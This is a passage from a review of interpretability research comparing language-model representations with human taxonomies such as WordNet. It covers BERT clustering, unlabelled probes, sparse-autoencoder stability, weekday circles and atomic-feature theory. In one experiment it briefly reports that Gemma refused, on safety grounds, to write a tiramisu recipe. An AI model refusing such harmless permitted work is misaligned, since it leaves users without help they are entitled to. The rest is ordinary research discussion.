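where *n*ₐ and *n*ᵦ are the numbers of vectors in the two groups and *m*ₐ and *m*ᵦ are their averages. At each step the method merges the pair with the lowest cost, so groups that lie close together merge early. Dalvi and colleagues stopped at 1,000 groups for each layer. If the merging continues past that point, its order forms a tree, in which two groups that merge with each other are siblings.

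Three annotators then looked at 279 of the groups from BERT's last layer, together with the sentences the words came from. They judged 243 of the groups (87.1%) meaningful. The standard was generous, since a shared suffix, a hyphen or a position at the start of the sentence was enough. But most of the annotators' 174 labels describe meaning, and some are very specific, such as American rock bands, cricket scores and *Game of Thrones*.

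Two of the groups contain decimal numbers and look almost identical as lists, but in the sentences, one group's numbers are percentages, as in "9.6%", and the other's are sums of money, as in "9.6 billion Euros". Standard part-of-speech tags label both as cardinal numbers, while BERT's activations separate them, so 9.6 can land in either group depending on the words around it. The two groups are siblings, and merging them gives a group of decimal numbers in general. BERT therefore has something close to the human category, plus a distinction inside it that the human scheme lacks.

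BERT's grouping of animals departs further from the textbook taxonomy. Dalvi and colleagues found that BERT separates animals by where they live. The land animals include ants, cobras, frogs and leopards, and the sea animals include salmon, crabs and octopuses. Habitat is a familiar way to sort animals, but WordNet groups leopards with salmon, as vertebrates, before it groups either with ants or crabs.

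Another group contains "Moms", "Granny" and "Aunt" along with "housekeeper", "Maid" and "Nanny". It also includes an occurrence of "housekeeping" from a sentence about a welfare office's accounts, which has nothing to do with women. An ontologist wouldn't write down this category, but it's easy to see how a model could learn it from text.

The tree is not evidence that BERT has a hierarchy, because Ward's method produces a tree from any set of vectors, even random ones. Better evidence comes from the annotators, who judged that 142 of 187 groups (75.9%) still formed a meaningful group when merged with their sibling. Dalvi and colleagues also had to choose the number of groups. They tried two standard techniques for finding a natural number, but neither produced a reliable one, so they settled on 1,000 as a compromise between many tiny groups and a few huge ones. "BERT's own categories" are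 therefore not a definite list in the way WordNet's synsets are.

### Counting matches

Dalvi and colleagues compared all 1,000 groups from the last layer with human schemes, counting a match when at least 90% of the occurrences in a group carried the same human label. By this measure, 30% of the groups matched a part of speech, 23% a pattern of capitalisation, and only 3.9% a WordNet category. When they merged the part-of-speech tags into nine coarse ones, such as verb and noun, part-of-speech matches rose to 50%.

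The same six researchers soon published much higher figures than the WordNet one, which on its own looks like strong evidence against the view that models learn the human taxonomy. In *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models*, Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues (2022) automated the comparison and applied it to seven models of the same generation, including BERT. Depending on the model, between 11% and 21% of the groups matched WordNet, and between 43.6% and 72.4% matched at least one human scheme. Several differences between the two experiments help explain the gap.

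| | Dalvi and colleagues | Sajjad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | last layer only | average over all layers |
| Words | occur 2 to 10 times in the sample | occur at least 10 times |
| What they count | occurrences | distinct words |
| Groups matching WordNet | 3.9% | 11% to 21% |

The choice of layer matters because WordNet matches are most common in the layers nearest the input and become rarer after the middle of the network, with the last layer having close to the fewest. This decline is expected because both teams looked up each word's WordNet label without regard to its context, while activations reflect more of the context in later layers.

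The choice of words matters because rare words in news stories are often names, and WordNet leaves out most names. A word missing from WordNet has no label, so it counts against a match. Suppose a group has 44 occurrences of words for people, such as "surgeon" and "nurse", and 6 surnames. Only 88% of the group carries the label for person, so it fails, although all 50 occurrences refer to people. A group made up entirely of footballers' surnames would also fail, even though "footballer" is an ordinary human category.

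Names may account for a large share of the failures. Sajjad and colleagues found that more than 98% of the groups that matched on capitalisation were named entities. If the same was true in the earlier experiment, more than a fifth of its groups consisted mostly of names. WordNet lists some famous people and places, so a group of capital cities might pass, but a group of German surnames would not.

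Counting occurrences instead of distinct words can raise or lower the result. For example, if a group contains "dog" nine times and "Rex" once, and only "dog" is labelled as an animal, then 90% of the group's occurrences have that label but only half of its distinct words do.

The formula printed by Sajjad and colleagues conflicts with an example in their appendix. The formula divides the number of words that the group shares with the human category by the size of the human category. Under this formula, a group of sea animals wouldn't match "animal", because it leaves out the land animals, and a group could match "noun" only if it contained nine tenths of all the nouns in the data. But in the appendix, a group consisting of "good" and "great" matches "adjective" because more than 90% of its words are adjectives, which means dividing by the size of the group, as in the earlier experiment.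 The printed formula is probably a slip, since hardly any group could have matched a large part of speech under it.

Both experiments also compared the groups only with WordNet's broad headings for synsets, such as animal, food, person and artifact. WordNet has 26 of these headings for nouns. A match with "animal" therefore doesn't show that a model has anything like WordNet's canine or carnivore, or that it arranges them in the same hierarchy.

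More seriously, the criterion doesn't separate the two positions it's supposed to test. A group matches if it lies inside a human category, however finely the model has divided that category. The percentages and the sums of money both match "cardinal number", so the best example of BERT drawing a distinction of its own counts as two agreements with the human scheme. But a group that mixes foods with plants counts as a failure because WordNet puts them in separate categories, even though most cooks wouldn't find the grouping strange.

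The overall figures have the same weakness. XLM-RoBERTa has the highest, 72.4%, partly because it breaks words into small pieces, and many of its groups are words that share a string of letters. Sajjad and colleagues included letter strings among their human schemes, so these groups count as matches. Some models with much lower overall figures, such as BERT, matched WordNet better.

Many of the unmatched groups were combinations of familiar categories. One contained names of countries and regions together with the related adjectives, and another contained verbs of thinking in several tenses. In this experiment, only 13% of the groups in the standard version of BERT matched a single part of speech, but 38% matched a combination of up to three. For XLM-RoBERTa, the figures were 24% and 65%. So a model can fail to match a scheme just because it groups together things that the scheme separates.

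### A probe that invents its own labels

Ward's method takes every number in the activation into account, so a strong but dull pattern, such as spelling, can hide a subtler one. Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020), in *Asking without Telling*, had already developed a more targeted approach, which falls between a probe and a clustering method. They trained a probe to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a phrase is a named entity, but gave it 32 unlabelled classes to work with:

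P(entity) = σ( log Σᵢ exp( *w*ᵢ · *x* ) )

Each class *i* has its own learned vector *w*ᵢ, and the probability is high if at least one class gives the activation *x* a high score. The training labels mark only whether each phrase is an entity, not whether it is a person or a date. If one of the classes still ends up containing mostly people, the difference between people and other entities must be fairly prominent in the activations.

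Without a constraint, the probe could put all the entities in one class, so Michael and colleagues added a penalty for using too few classes and another for spreading a single phrase over several. In a preliminary test on BERT, these penalties lowered the probe's accuracy on the yes-or-no question from 96% to 88%. The classes therefore reflect both the structure of the activations and the researchers' preference for many distinct groups.

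They applied the method to a large version of BERT and to ELMo, a slightly older model with a different design. They compared the classes with human labels using a score that reaches 1 for a perfect match.

| Human label | ELMo | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.81 | 0.48 |
| Date | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| Organisation | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Event | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Language | 0.01 | 0.01 |

ELMo has a clear category for people, while BERT groups them with countries and nationalities. Human annotators distinguish cardinal numbers ("three") from ordinal ones ("third"), but both models group small cardinals, up to about seven, with the ordinals and keep larger numbers separate.

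The models also differed from the human scheme in how they sorted the roles of phrases in a sentence, such as who acts and who is affected. Michael and colleagues measured the effective number of classes, which gives little weight to classes with few members. This number was 8.7 for the human annotations, 18.7 for BERT and 22.4 for ELMo. Some of the extra classes may correspond to real differences in meaning, because the human scheme uses one label for roles that vary from verb to verb. For example, the person who eats something and the person who owns something can both get the label for the first argument.

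A category that emerges in this way is stronger evidence than an ordinary probe's success, because this probe had no examples of the category to fit. But Michael and colleagues warn that their method can miss structure that is there, so a category's failure to emerge is only weak evidence. The near-zero score for languages isn't enough to conclude that BERT fails to distinguish languages from laws.

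Sparse autoencoders also work without labels, but they can assign several categories to the same activation. Ward's method puts each activation in exactly one group, and the probe's training pushes it towards doing much the same. If a word is a surname, German, capitalised and the first in its sentence, a sparse autoencoder can use a separate latent for each property.

### Newer models

All of these results come from small, older models, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. A more recent comparison, *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025), covers more than 40 models, some of them far larger. It sorts their vectors for 1,049 items into groups and compares the groups with categories that people use. Every model did better than chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the large version of BERT scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size. So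 size alone doesn't seem to bring a model's groups closer to human ones.

Unlike the WordNet count, this study had little chance of finding a category that people lack, because the researchers chose the items from human categories and set the procedure to make the same number of groups as people do. The models' groups roughly matched the human categories, but the models matched people much less closely on which members of a category are typical. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, for example, and for most of the models the correlation with such judgments was below 0.2.

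### Concepts with no human equivalent

Some ontologies lack categories that people understand easily, such as habitats, sums of money and American rock bands. A model might also have categories that people can't understand. Dalvi and colleagues thought this plausible, and 36 of their 279 groups made no sense to the annotators. Some definitions of a concept exclude such categories. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), for example, defines a concept as a "human-understandable description" of something a model has learned to represent. A model could still represent something people can't understand, but it wouldn't count as a concept under that definition.

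In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) propose a research programme to look for distinctions that a model represents and uses but that people cannot adequately relate to a human concept. They call these xeno-representations. They consider it an open empirical question whether any current model has them, and their examples are hypothetical.

Their formal argument is that there are more properties than descriptions. They treat each possible state of a layer as a point in a space, and a property as any set of points, such as the states in which the model represents Paris. If there are infinitely many states, Cantor's theorem implies that there are uncountably many properties. Descriptions are finite strings of symbols, and there are only countably many of those. So some properties have no description in English, mathematics or code.

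Real computers store numbers with limited precision, so the number of states is finite and a list of states can in principle describe any property. But the list may be too long to be practical. A layer with just 20 on-off switches has about a million states, and the number of possible properties has more than 300,000 digits.

The mathematics is correct but shows very little about language models. The same argument applies to an idealized mercury thermometer, whose column can stand at infinitely many heights, and nobody thinks thermometers have alien concepts. Almost all of the uncountably many properties are arbitrary collections of states that play no role in any computation. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge this, and count something as a representation only if it tracks a regularity and the model uses it. The argument shows that indescribable representations could exist, but not whether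 training ever produces one.

They also argue that existing research is biased towards familiar concepts, because probes start from human labels and researchers who use unlabelled methods still tend to judge the results by whether somebody can name them. This is a fair criticism of the experiments that begin with WordNet. It has less force against Dalvi and colleagues, who formed their groups before anyone tried to name them and still found that most had a recognisable theme. But their method could only find groups of words, and a representation that matters for planning a paragraph, for example, might not correspond to any such group.

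To qualify as a xeno-representation, a candidate would have to pass three tests:

- Researchers can find the same internal structure again across a defined set of contexts.
- Changing it has a specific and repeatable effect on the model's computation or behaviour.
- Attempts to describe what it stands for give poor or inconsistent results, even though the structure itself is stable.

The first two tests are demanding, and they are useful even if models have no alien concepts. They would also improve on the clustering experiments, in which nobody changed an activation to see whether BERT uses the groups. The third test is weaker because it counts a failure to find a description as evidence about the model, when the failure could also be due to the people looking or to how long they looked. Pierucci and colleagues imagine a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in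 music and a legal exception that changes how one reads a rule. Most readers will think of "overturned expectation" within a few seconds. They point out that this description may not be exactly right, but human descriptions of human concepts are often inexact too.

### New words for a model's concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, start from the premise that people and models divide up the world differently, and suggest coining new words for the model's concepts. If researchers find a unit that responds to something like sentiment and call it "sentiment", they'll tend to assume that it matches their own concept of sentiment. A new name would remind them that they still have to find out whether it does.

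The main example of a concept that people lacked comes from chess. Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any human, and taught them to four grandmasters who had all won world titles. The concepts were new to the grandmasters, but they could learn them. So human vocabulary can later gain a concept it once lacked. AlphaZero is also a poor guide to language models, because it learned by playing against itself, without human games to imitate. A model trained on human writing has far more opportunity to pick up human categories.

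Hewitt and colleagues also tried the idea on a Gemma model, which they had write several answers to each instruction and score them. They then added a new word to the model's vocabulary and trained only that word's input vector. The training made Gemma favour answers it had scored highly over those it had scored badly when given the prompt "Give me a response you think is", followed by the new word. The new word therefore stands for whatever Gemma scores highly, which may differ from what people mean by "good".

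When they asked for answers that were "extremely" the new word, Gemma scored the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not" the new word. The difference is modest, partly because Gemma gives most things a 4. The answers themselves are more informative. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely not the new word, Gemma refused on safety grounds, and refusals were often among the answers it scored lowest. So the experiment reveals something about Gemma's standard of quality, but what it reveals can be explained in an English sentence.

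In a follow-up paper, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), researchers trained a new word that made a small Gemma model answer in a single sentence, then asked the model for synonyms. One of its suggestions was "lack". They call this a machine-only synonym, meaning a word that has a real effect on the model although people wouldn't see the connection. This is good evidence that Gemma's associations between words differ from ours. It is weaker evidence that Gemma has a concept of its own, because the researchers chose the concept, "answer in one sentence", themselves.

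Hewitt and colleagues accept that existing words may be enough to describe any concept, but argue for coining new ones because the descriptions could be too long to be useful. Someone who had no word for "house" could still describe one, but would struggle to talk about houseboats and courthouses. This is a sensible case for new vocabulary, but their position is compatible with people being able to come to understand every concept in a model.

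### Groups that the annotators couldn't name

There is some direct evidence on whether groups that people could not name are beyond human understanding. In *Can LLMs facilitate interpretation of pre-trained language models?*, Mousi, Durrani and Dalvi (2023) gave ChatGPT the word lists from groups in BERT that people had already annotated, and asked for a short label for each. ChatGPT successfully labelled 21 of the 26 groups in their comparison that the annotators had found uninterpretable or meaningless.

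The strength of this evidence depends on how good the labels are. Three human judges rated ChatGPT's labels for the whole collection and found 90.7% acceptable. They considered about three quarters of the acceptable labels accurate and the rest imprecise, though they agreed only moderately on which were which. ChatGPT's labels were better than the original human labels in 82 cases, equally good in 121 and worse in 58.

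ChatGPT also produces plausible labels that miss what the words have in common. It labelled a group of third-person singular verbs "Actions/Events in News Articles", naming a topic when the words shared a grammatical form. A loose enough label can fit almost any list of words. A stricter test would be whether people given the label can predict which new words fall into the group.

Still, the result makes it risky to infer that a concept is alien because annotators failed to name it. The annotators worked through hundreds of word clouds, and they may fail to name a group because they lack the knowledge it depends on. Elsewhere in BERT, ChatGPT identified groups such as "Cities and universities in the southeastern United States". WordNet has no such category, and someone who didn't know the region might see only a jumble of names, but it is an ordinary human category.

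That leaves five groups for which neither the annotators nor ChatGPT found a satisfactory label. They could be noise from the clustering, human categories that everyone missed, or real distinctions that people lack. Clustering can't show which, because it doesn't show whether BERT uses the groups.

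## The case that a model has no single set of categories

Dalvi and colleagues merged BERT's activations into groups and chose to stop at 1,000. If they had continued to 500, some of BERT's "own categories" would have merged into broader ones. People who think models learn the human taxonomy and people who think models form their own categories both assume that a model contains a definite list of categories to compare with the ontology. Other researchers think the question of whether a model matches WordNet has no answer until someone chooses a method, a number of categories and perhaps even a random starting point.

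Most of their evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, the tool that many researchers had hoped would find the list.

### Bigger dictionaries

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, said the units in such a list would have to be unique (no other set would do as well), complete (nothing missing) and atomic (no unit made of smaller ones). They trained eight sparse autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents, and also used two published autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B.

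To test for completeness, Leask and colleagues stitched latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. An autoencoder's reconstruction is a sum, so they could add one more latent and check the error. If the error falls, the smaller dictionary lacked that information, and they call the latent novel. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already had the information and the sum now counts it twice, so they replace the smaller dictionary's version with the larger one's. Trying every combination would take far too long, so for GPT-2 they counted a latent as novel if its direction had a cosine below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller dictionary.

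By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary were novel compared with the smallest. One of them activates on the phrase "make sure", and its cosine similarity to its nearest counterparts in the smallest dictionary was only about 0.3. On text where this latent is active, the smaller dictionary's error rose by 0.59, twice the increase in the larger dictionary's error.

This alone is weak evidence against a single list, since a small dictionary could be the first part of the right one. The stronger evidence is that some latents in the larger dictionaries each resembled several latents in the smaller one. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six latents can have one for each colour and shape, so a blue square activates two. A dictionary of nine can instead have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. Training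 rewards having few active latents, so the larger dictionary may learn "blue square" without ever learning "blue".

Leask and colleagues looked for such compounds by training a second autoencoder on the first one's directions. It rebuilt 49,152 directions from 2,304 latents, using about four for each. The latent for Albert Einstein split into science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The one for the Android operating system split into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also looked much like the latents of a small autoencoder trained directly on GPT-2.

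The parts explain only 55% of the variance in the directions, which leaves much of "Einstein" unexplained. The second autoencoder also has the same built-in preference for few active latents as the first, so there is no special reason to treat its latents as atomic. An ontology doesn't need atomic entries either. WordNet has an entry for dog, which it classes as both a canine and a domestic animal. Which compounds get an entry depends on the dictionary size the researcher picked, and this is a more serious problem for a comparison with WordNet. Leask and colleagues advise picking whichever size suits the task. They studied only two models and no very large dictionaries, and they are unsure whether canonical units exist at all.

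### The same training with a different seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random seed, which sets the numbers training starts from.

The latents of two dictionaries come in no particular order, so Paulo and Belrose paired them using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. Each latent has one vector that detects it in the activation and another that it adds to the reconstruction. They counted a latent as shared if pairing by each vector gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 both times.

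Only 42% of about 32,000 latents were shared between autoencoders trained on Pythia 160M, a small open model. For Llama 3 8B, the autoencoders had 131,000 latents and shared 30% of them. Among nine autoencoders trained on Pythia, about 35% of a typical autoencoder's latents appeared in none of the other eight.

Many of the latents without a close match in the other dictionary were still interpretable. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. The latent it was paired with had a cosine similarity to it of just 0.10 and was active on parts of words, often foreign ones. Someone comparing the first dictionary with an ontology of legal terms would have found a match that the second might not contain.

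The amount of overlap depends heavily on how the autoencoders are built and trained. Autoencoders trained with a penalty on activity agreed more than those that keep a fixed number of the largest latents. Earlier researchers had found more than 90% agreement for GPT-2 using an activity penalty and smaller dictionaries. Longer training also increased agreement, but larger dictionaries agreed less, when one would expect them to agree more if they were approaching a single correct list. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and not a list of what the model truly uses.

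That conclusion is about the tool more than the model. The tool's training loss has many local minima, and runs with different seeds end up in different ones. The model could still have one true set of units, with each run finding a different part of it. An argument that no such set exists needs evidence about the representations themselves.

### The circle of weekdays

Some of that evidence comes from concepts that don't lie along a single direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped GPT-2's latents by the similarity of their directions and examined the activations each group reconstructed. In one group, the activations for the days of the week lay on a circle in calendar order. The months and the years of the twentieth century showed the same pattern.

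If Monday is day 0, the ideal position of day *k* is

( cos(2π*k*/7), sin(2π*k*/7) )

| Day | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

Neither column is a category anyone would put in an ontology, because the two numbers make sense only as a pair. The first column is roughly "close to Monday", and turning the axes a little would make it "close to Tuesday" without changing the distances between the days.

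Engels and colleagues call a feature with several numbers reducible if rotating and shifting the axes can split it into parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude are an example of the first kind, and dog breeds are an example of the second, since a poodle can't also be a beagle. The circle can't be split either way. If the first number is 0.62, the second has to be 0.78 or −0.78, so they aren't independent, and both are active for most days of the week.

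Seven yes-or-no categories can identify the day of the week, but they don't capture the order of the days, because Monday is as different from Tuesday as from Thursday. An is-a tree with the seven days as siblings has the same defect, since every pair is two links apart. On a circle with the days evenly spaced in order, "two days later" is the same turn of about 103 degrees from any starting day, while a list would need a separate rule for each.

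Models also seem to use the circle. Engels and colleagues gave them prompts like "Two days from Monday is" and moved the position on the circle to a different day. They replaced the rest of the activation for the day word with its average over all the prompts. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. Mistral 7B got 31 of the 49 questions right and Llama 3 8B got 29. GPT-2 also has a circle but got only 8 right, about what guessing would give, so a model can have the circle without being able to do the arithmetic.

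*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) casts doubt on whether the circle of weekdays represents time continuously. Engels and colleagues had suggested that it does, because "very late on Monday" lies a little closer to Tuesday. But in Llama 3.1 8B, clock times moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, when neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases unrelated to time, like "very rainy", moved it about as much. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the hour that the model predicted for a train by less than 0.02 hours, while a push of the same size in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours.

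When a sentence left the day uncertain ("Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday"), the activation moved inwards, towards the centre of the circle, rather than round it towards the other day. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to be arranged in a circle. They also cite 2026 work by Sheridan Feucht and others, who found that Llama uses base-10 addition for sums with cyclic concepts, so a model may have the circle but calculate some other way.

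A list of seven days is therefore a better description than the first experiments suggested, though it still leaves out their order and the degree of confidence. It's unclear how common such features are. Engels and colleagues searched 1,000 groups of latents and were surprised not to find more that they could interpret.

### Holism

Philosophers who are holists about meaning make a more general version of the argument. They think an expression gets its meaning from its relations to other expressions and has none by itself. Language models seem to fit this view, because what matters about a word's vector is which other vectors are near it. For example, two models with different numbers of dimensions can give "king" the same neighbours.

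In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2026) argues that sparse autoencoders don't show that word meanings are built from parts, even if "king" is the sum of latents for masculine, royal and leader. If every English word were printed on its own sheet of paper and each sheet were cut into ten strips, many strips would be identical, and many words could be rebuilt from a common stock of strips. But the strips wouldn't be parts of the words' meanings. Likewise, the fact that latents add up to an activation doesn't show that they are parts of a word's meaning.

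Grindrod then examines the latents that are active when a small model processes "growing" near the start of *Moby-Dick*. The four main ones are for forms of "grow", for words ending in "-ing", for words that predict "me" or "myself", and for verbs to do with the body. The first gives nearly all of the word's meaning, and it is hardly simpler than the word itself. The philosopher Jerry Fodor had a related objection to definitions. If "red" means coloured plus something else, that something else has to pick out red by itself, so "coloured" adds nothing.

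Grindrod objects that a dictionary of labelled latents leaves out how the latents relate to each other, and would instead put words and latents in one network where the strength of each link reflects similarity of meaning. There is good evidence that latents are related. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) recorded which of about 16,000 latents in Gemma 2 2B tend to be active in the same stretches of text. Latents that were active together also tended to have similar directions, far more than expected by chance, and those for mathematics and computer code formed a large cluster of their own.

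If this is right, asking whether one latent matches one synset is the wrong test, because it ignores the relations that give each its meaning. It would be fairer to compare whole patterns of relations, as Qin and colleagues do when they correlate a model's cosines with distances in WordNet's tree. But the argument is weaker against ontologies than against lists of labels, because WordNet already links its synsets to one another. The clusters Li and colleagues report are also compatible with the view that latents have meanings of their own and are merely related.

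Grindrod's network also requires countable latents, because there is always a third direction between any two, and a network with infinitely many nodes would be hard to make sense of. Grindrod replies that we shouldn't expect a meaningful feature halfway between the ones for salt and for air conditioning. Gupta and colleagues found empty stretches between the weekdays, which gives this reply some support in one case. But a countable set of units with relations between them is not very different from an ontology, so the holist has to explain why there couldn't be a right one.

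### Latents that recur

One reply to these arguments is that some latents do recur when autoencoders are trained with different seeds. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with a different seed and 16,384 latents. On average, a latent had a close match in about 75% of the other autoencoders, but most latents recurred in either nearly all of them or almost none.

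Stable latents matter more than unstable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing some of the stable latents worsened the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable latents also respond more often to parts of words. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their descriptions, compared with 11% for stable ones.

Taken together, the unstable latents still covered much the same region of the space from one seed to the next, although their individual directions differed. For example, two autoencoders can both find the weekday plane but place their latents at different angles within it, because the plane has no natural axes. Autoencoders trained from different seeds may therefore find the same structure but divide it differently.

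The 75% is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but their dictionaries were two to eight times larger, and larger dictionaries overlap less. Gerasimov and colleagues also compared only the directions that latents add to the reconstruction, which is an easier test. Still, a core of latents recurs in nearly every run, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the dictionary is entirely up to the researcher.

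### A theory of atoms

There are also mathematical reasons to expect a unique answer under the right conditions. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, suppose that every activation *x* is an exact sum of a few basic directions:

*x* = *A* *z*

The columns of *A* are the directions of the atoms, and *z* lists how strongly each atom is present. There may be far more atoms than dimensions, but at most *K* are active at once. They also suppose that for some constant γ above zero,

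‖ *A* *v* ‖ ≥ γ ‖ *v* ‖

whenever *v* has at most 2*K* entries that aren't zero. This stops different combinations of atoms from giving the same activation. Suppose *z* and *z*′ both did. Then *A*(*z* − *z*′) would be zero. Each list has at most *K* active atoms, so their difference has at most 2*K*, and the inequality forces the difference to be zero as well. The two lists are the same.

So far this shows only that the atoms in *A* can describe an activation in one way. Another dictionary might describe it with different atoms. Peng and colleagues prove that no other dictionary can describe every activation exactly with fewer active atoms. They also prove that a smaller dictionary would sometimes need at least twice as many active atoms at once, and that any dictionary that describes every activation exactly with the same size and the same *K* must be *A* with its atoms in a different order.

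The theorem requires data in which every combination of *K* atoms occurs, with strengths that vary freely. The coloured shapes fail this condition because no shape is both red and blue, and a shape is either blue or not, with no variation in strength. Ordinary text surely fails it too, as most combinations of concepts never occur.

A second theorem covers less perfect cases. It allows a dictionary that is too small and that only comes close to the best possible reconstruction. Provided that the number of active latents is right and no two atoms always occur together, the dictionary recovers an atom *i* if

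*p*ᵢ ≥ *C* × *T*

where *p*ᵢ is how often the atom is active, *C* is a constant, and *T* is the combined frequency of all the atoms too rare to fit in the dictionary. In other words, small dictionaries find the commonest atoms and larger ones should keep those and add rarer ones.

Peng and colleagues tested predictions that follow from this on two large embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 latents had a match in each of the five larger ones. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions. For principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions in which data vary most, the figure was typically 1% and at most 15%, so the agreement doesn't come only from similarity between the texts. They also predicted that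 large enough dictionaries would have latents for both general and specific categories. For word prefixes, places and species, the two largest sizes did best at every level.

On this theory, compounds like "blue square" are molecules, which an autoencoder learns when it has too few latents or can use too few at a time. One latent in a dictionary of 4,096 responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the *Transformers* films, while the largest dictionary had separate latents for these. Leask and colleagues found compounds in their larger dictionaries, but those dictionaries used about as many latents at a time as the small ones, roughly 35 to 44. Peng and colleagues let the number rise from 32 to 128. That may explain why their results differ, though one team studied GPT-2's activations and the other studied embeddings of whole texts. Nobody has run the three tests on the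 activations inside a language model.

Peng and colleagues think atoms can also account for circles. Atoms whose activity is correlated can produce curved shapes, and small sets of latents recovered such shapes for dates and colours. But the tests don't show that a model uses the atoms, because they only compare dictionaries with each other and with labelled data, without changing any activations.

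### Features that somebody planted

*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) tests whether autoencoders recover the true features in their data or merge them into compounds. Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so the paper uses artificial data made from 256 known features, each with its own direction in a 64-dimensional space. About eight features are active in a typical sample. In some versions of the data, certain features can appear only when a "parent" feature does.

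In 200 training runs under the main protocol and 3,300 with a more usual way of training, no autoencoder recovered all 256 features, and none merged a pair by Plascencia's strict definition. Full recovery was impossible in 1,100 of the runs because the dictionary had only 128 latents. A feature counted as recovered if it had its own latent with a cosine of at least 0.95, and no setting recovered more than 4.6% of the features on average. Yet the autoencoders rebuilt the data almost perfectly. In the main runs, they used 10 to 28 times as many active latents as there were active features. Plascencia calls this a diffuse phase. Training for twice as long made no real difference in the setting where Plascencia tried it.

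This doesn't refute the theory of atoms, because the second theorem assumes the right number of active latents and these autoencoders used far too many. They were the plain kind, which only penalises activity, while Peng and colleagues' design sets a hard limit on the number of active latents. Plascencia tested one set of artificial features and doesn't claim that recovery is impossible.

But the experiment weakens some of the evidence on both sides. It shows that a good reconstruction is not evidence that an autoencoder has found the true features. It also raises a question about the cosine threshold of 0.7 that most of these studies use for a match, which corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. In Plascencia's best setting for alignment in the main runs, the typical feature had a latent with a cosine of about 0.73. More than half the features would therefore have had a match at the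 0.7 threshold, though almost none had a latent that pointed in nearly the same direction. A cosine of 0.7 is much harder to reach by accident in the thousands of dimensions of a large model, so the recurring latents are not a coincidence. They could still recur without closely matching whatever the model uses.

Nobody knows how many atoms are active at once in a real language model, or whether it has atoms at all. To apply the theorem, a researcher has to guess that number, and a dictionary trained on a wrong guess may still reconstruct the activations well and have sensible labels.

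## Whether the taxonomy's geometry comes from meaning, word statistics or the measurement

Critics say the best evidence that models learn the WordNet hierarchy has a problem similar to that of autoencoders, which can give tidy results without finding the features a model uses. Park and colleagues found that in Gemma 2B, the difference between a category's vector and a subcategory's is perpendicular to the category's vector. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) got the same pattern from made-up categories and from a model with random vectors in place of trained ones. Nava and Wyart think the pattern is real but trace it to how often words appear near each other in text.

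### Toasters and penguins

The first objection began with a blog post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* (2024), which ran Park and colleagues' code on two sets of word lists from ChatGPT. One set sorted words for emotions under joy, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust. The other had five nonsense categories of roughly 100 words each, the first of which included "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine". Both sets gave plots much like the ones for animals. Even the nonsense words clustered at the corners of a simplex (a triangle, or its equivalent with more corners), as mammals, birds and fish had.

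In the later version, Golechha and colleagues also replaced Gemma's unembedding vectors with random ones, and the animal categories still formed the same shapes. They concluded that Park and colleagues' results are "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces".

Their explanation starts with the whitening transform, which gives the token vectors the same spread in every direction. Whitening could make all the token vectors perpendicular to one another if the model had at least as many dimensions as tokens. This is impossible in Gemma 2B, which has about 256,000 tokens and only 2,048 dimensions, but random vectors in that many dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway. The cosine between two of them averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√2048, or about 0.022.

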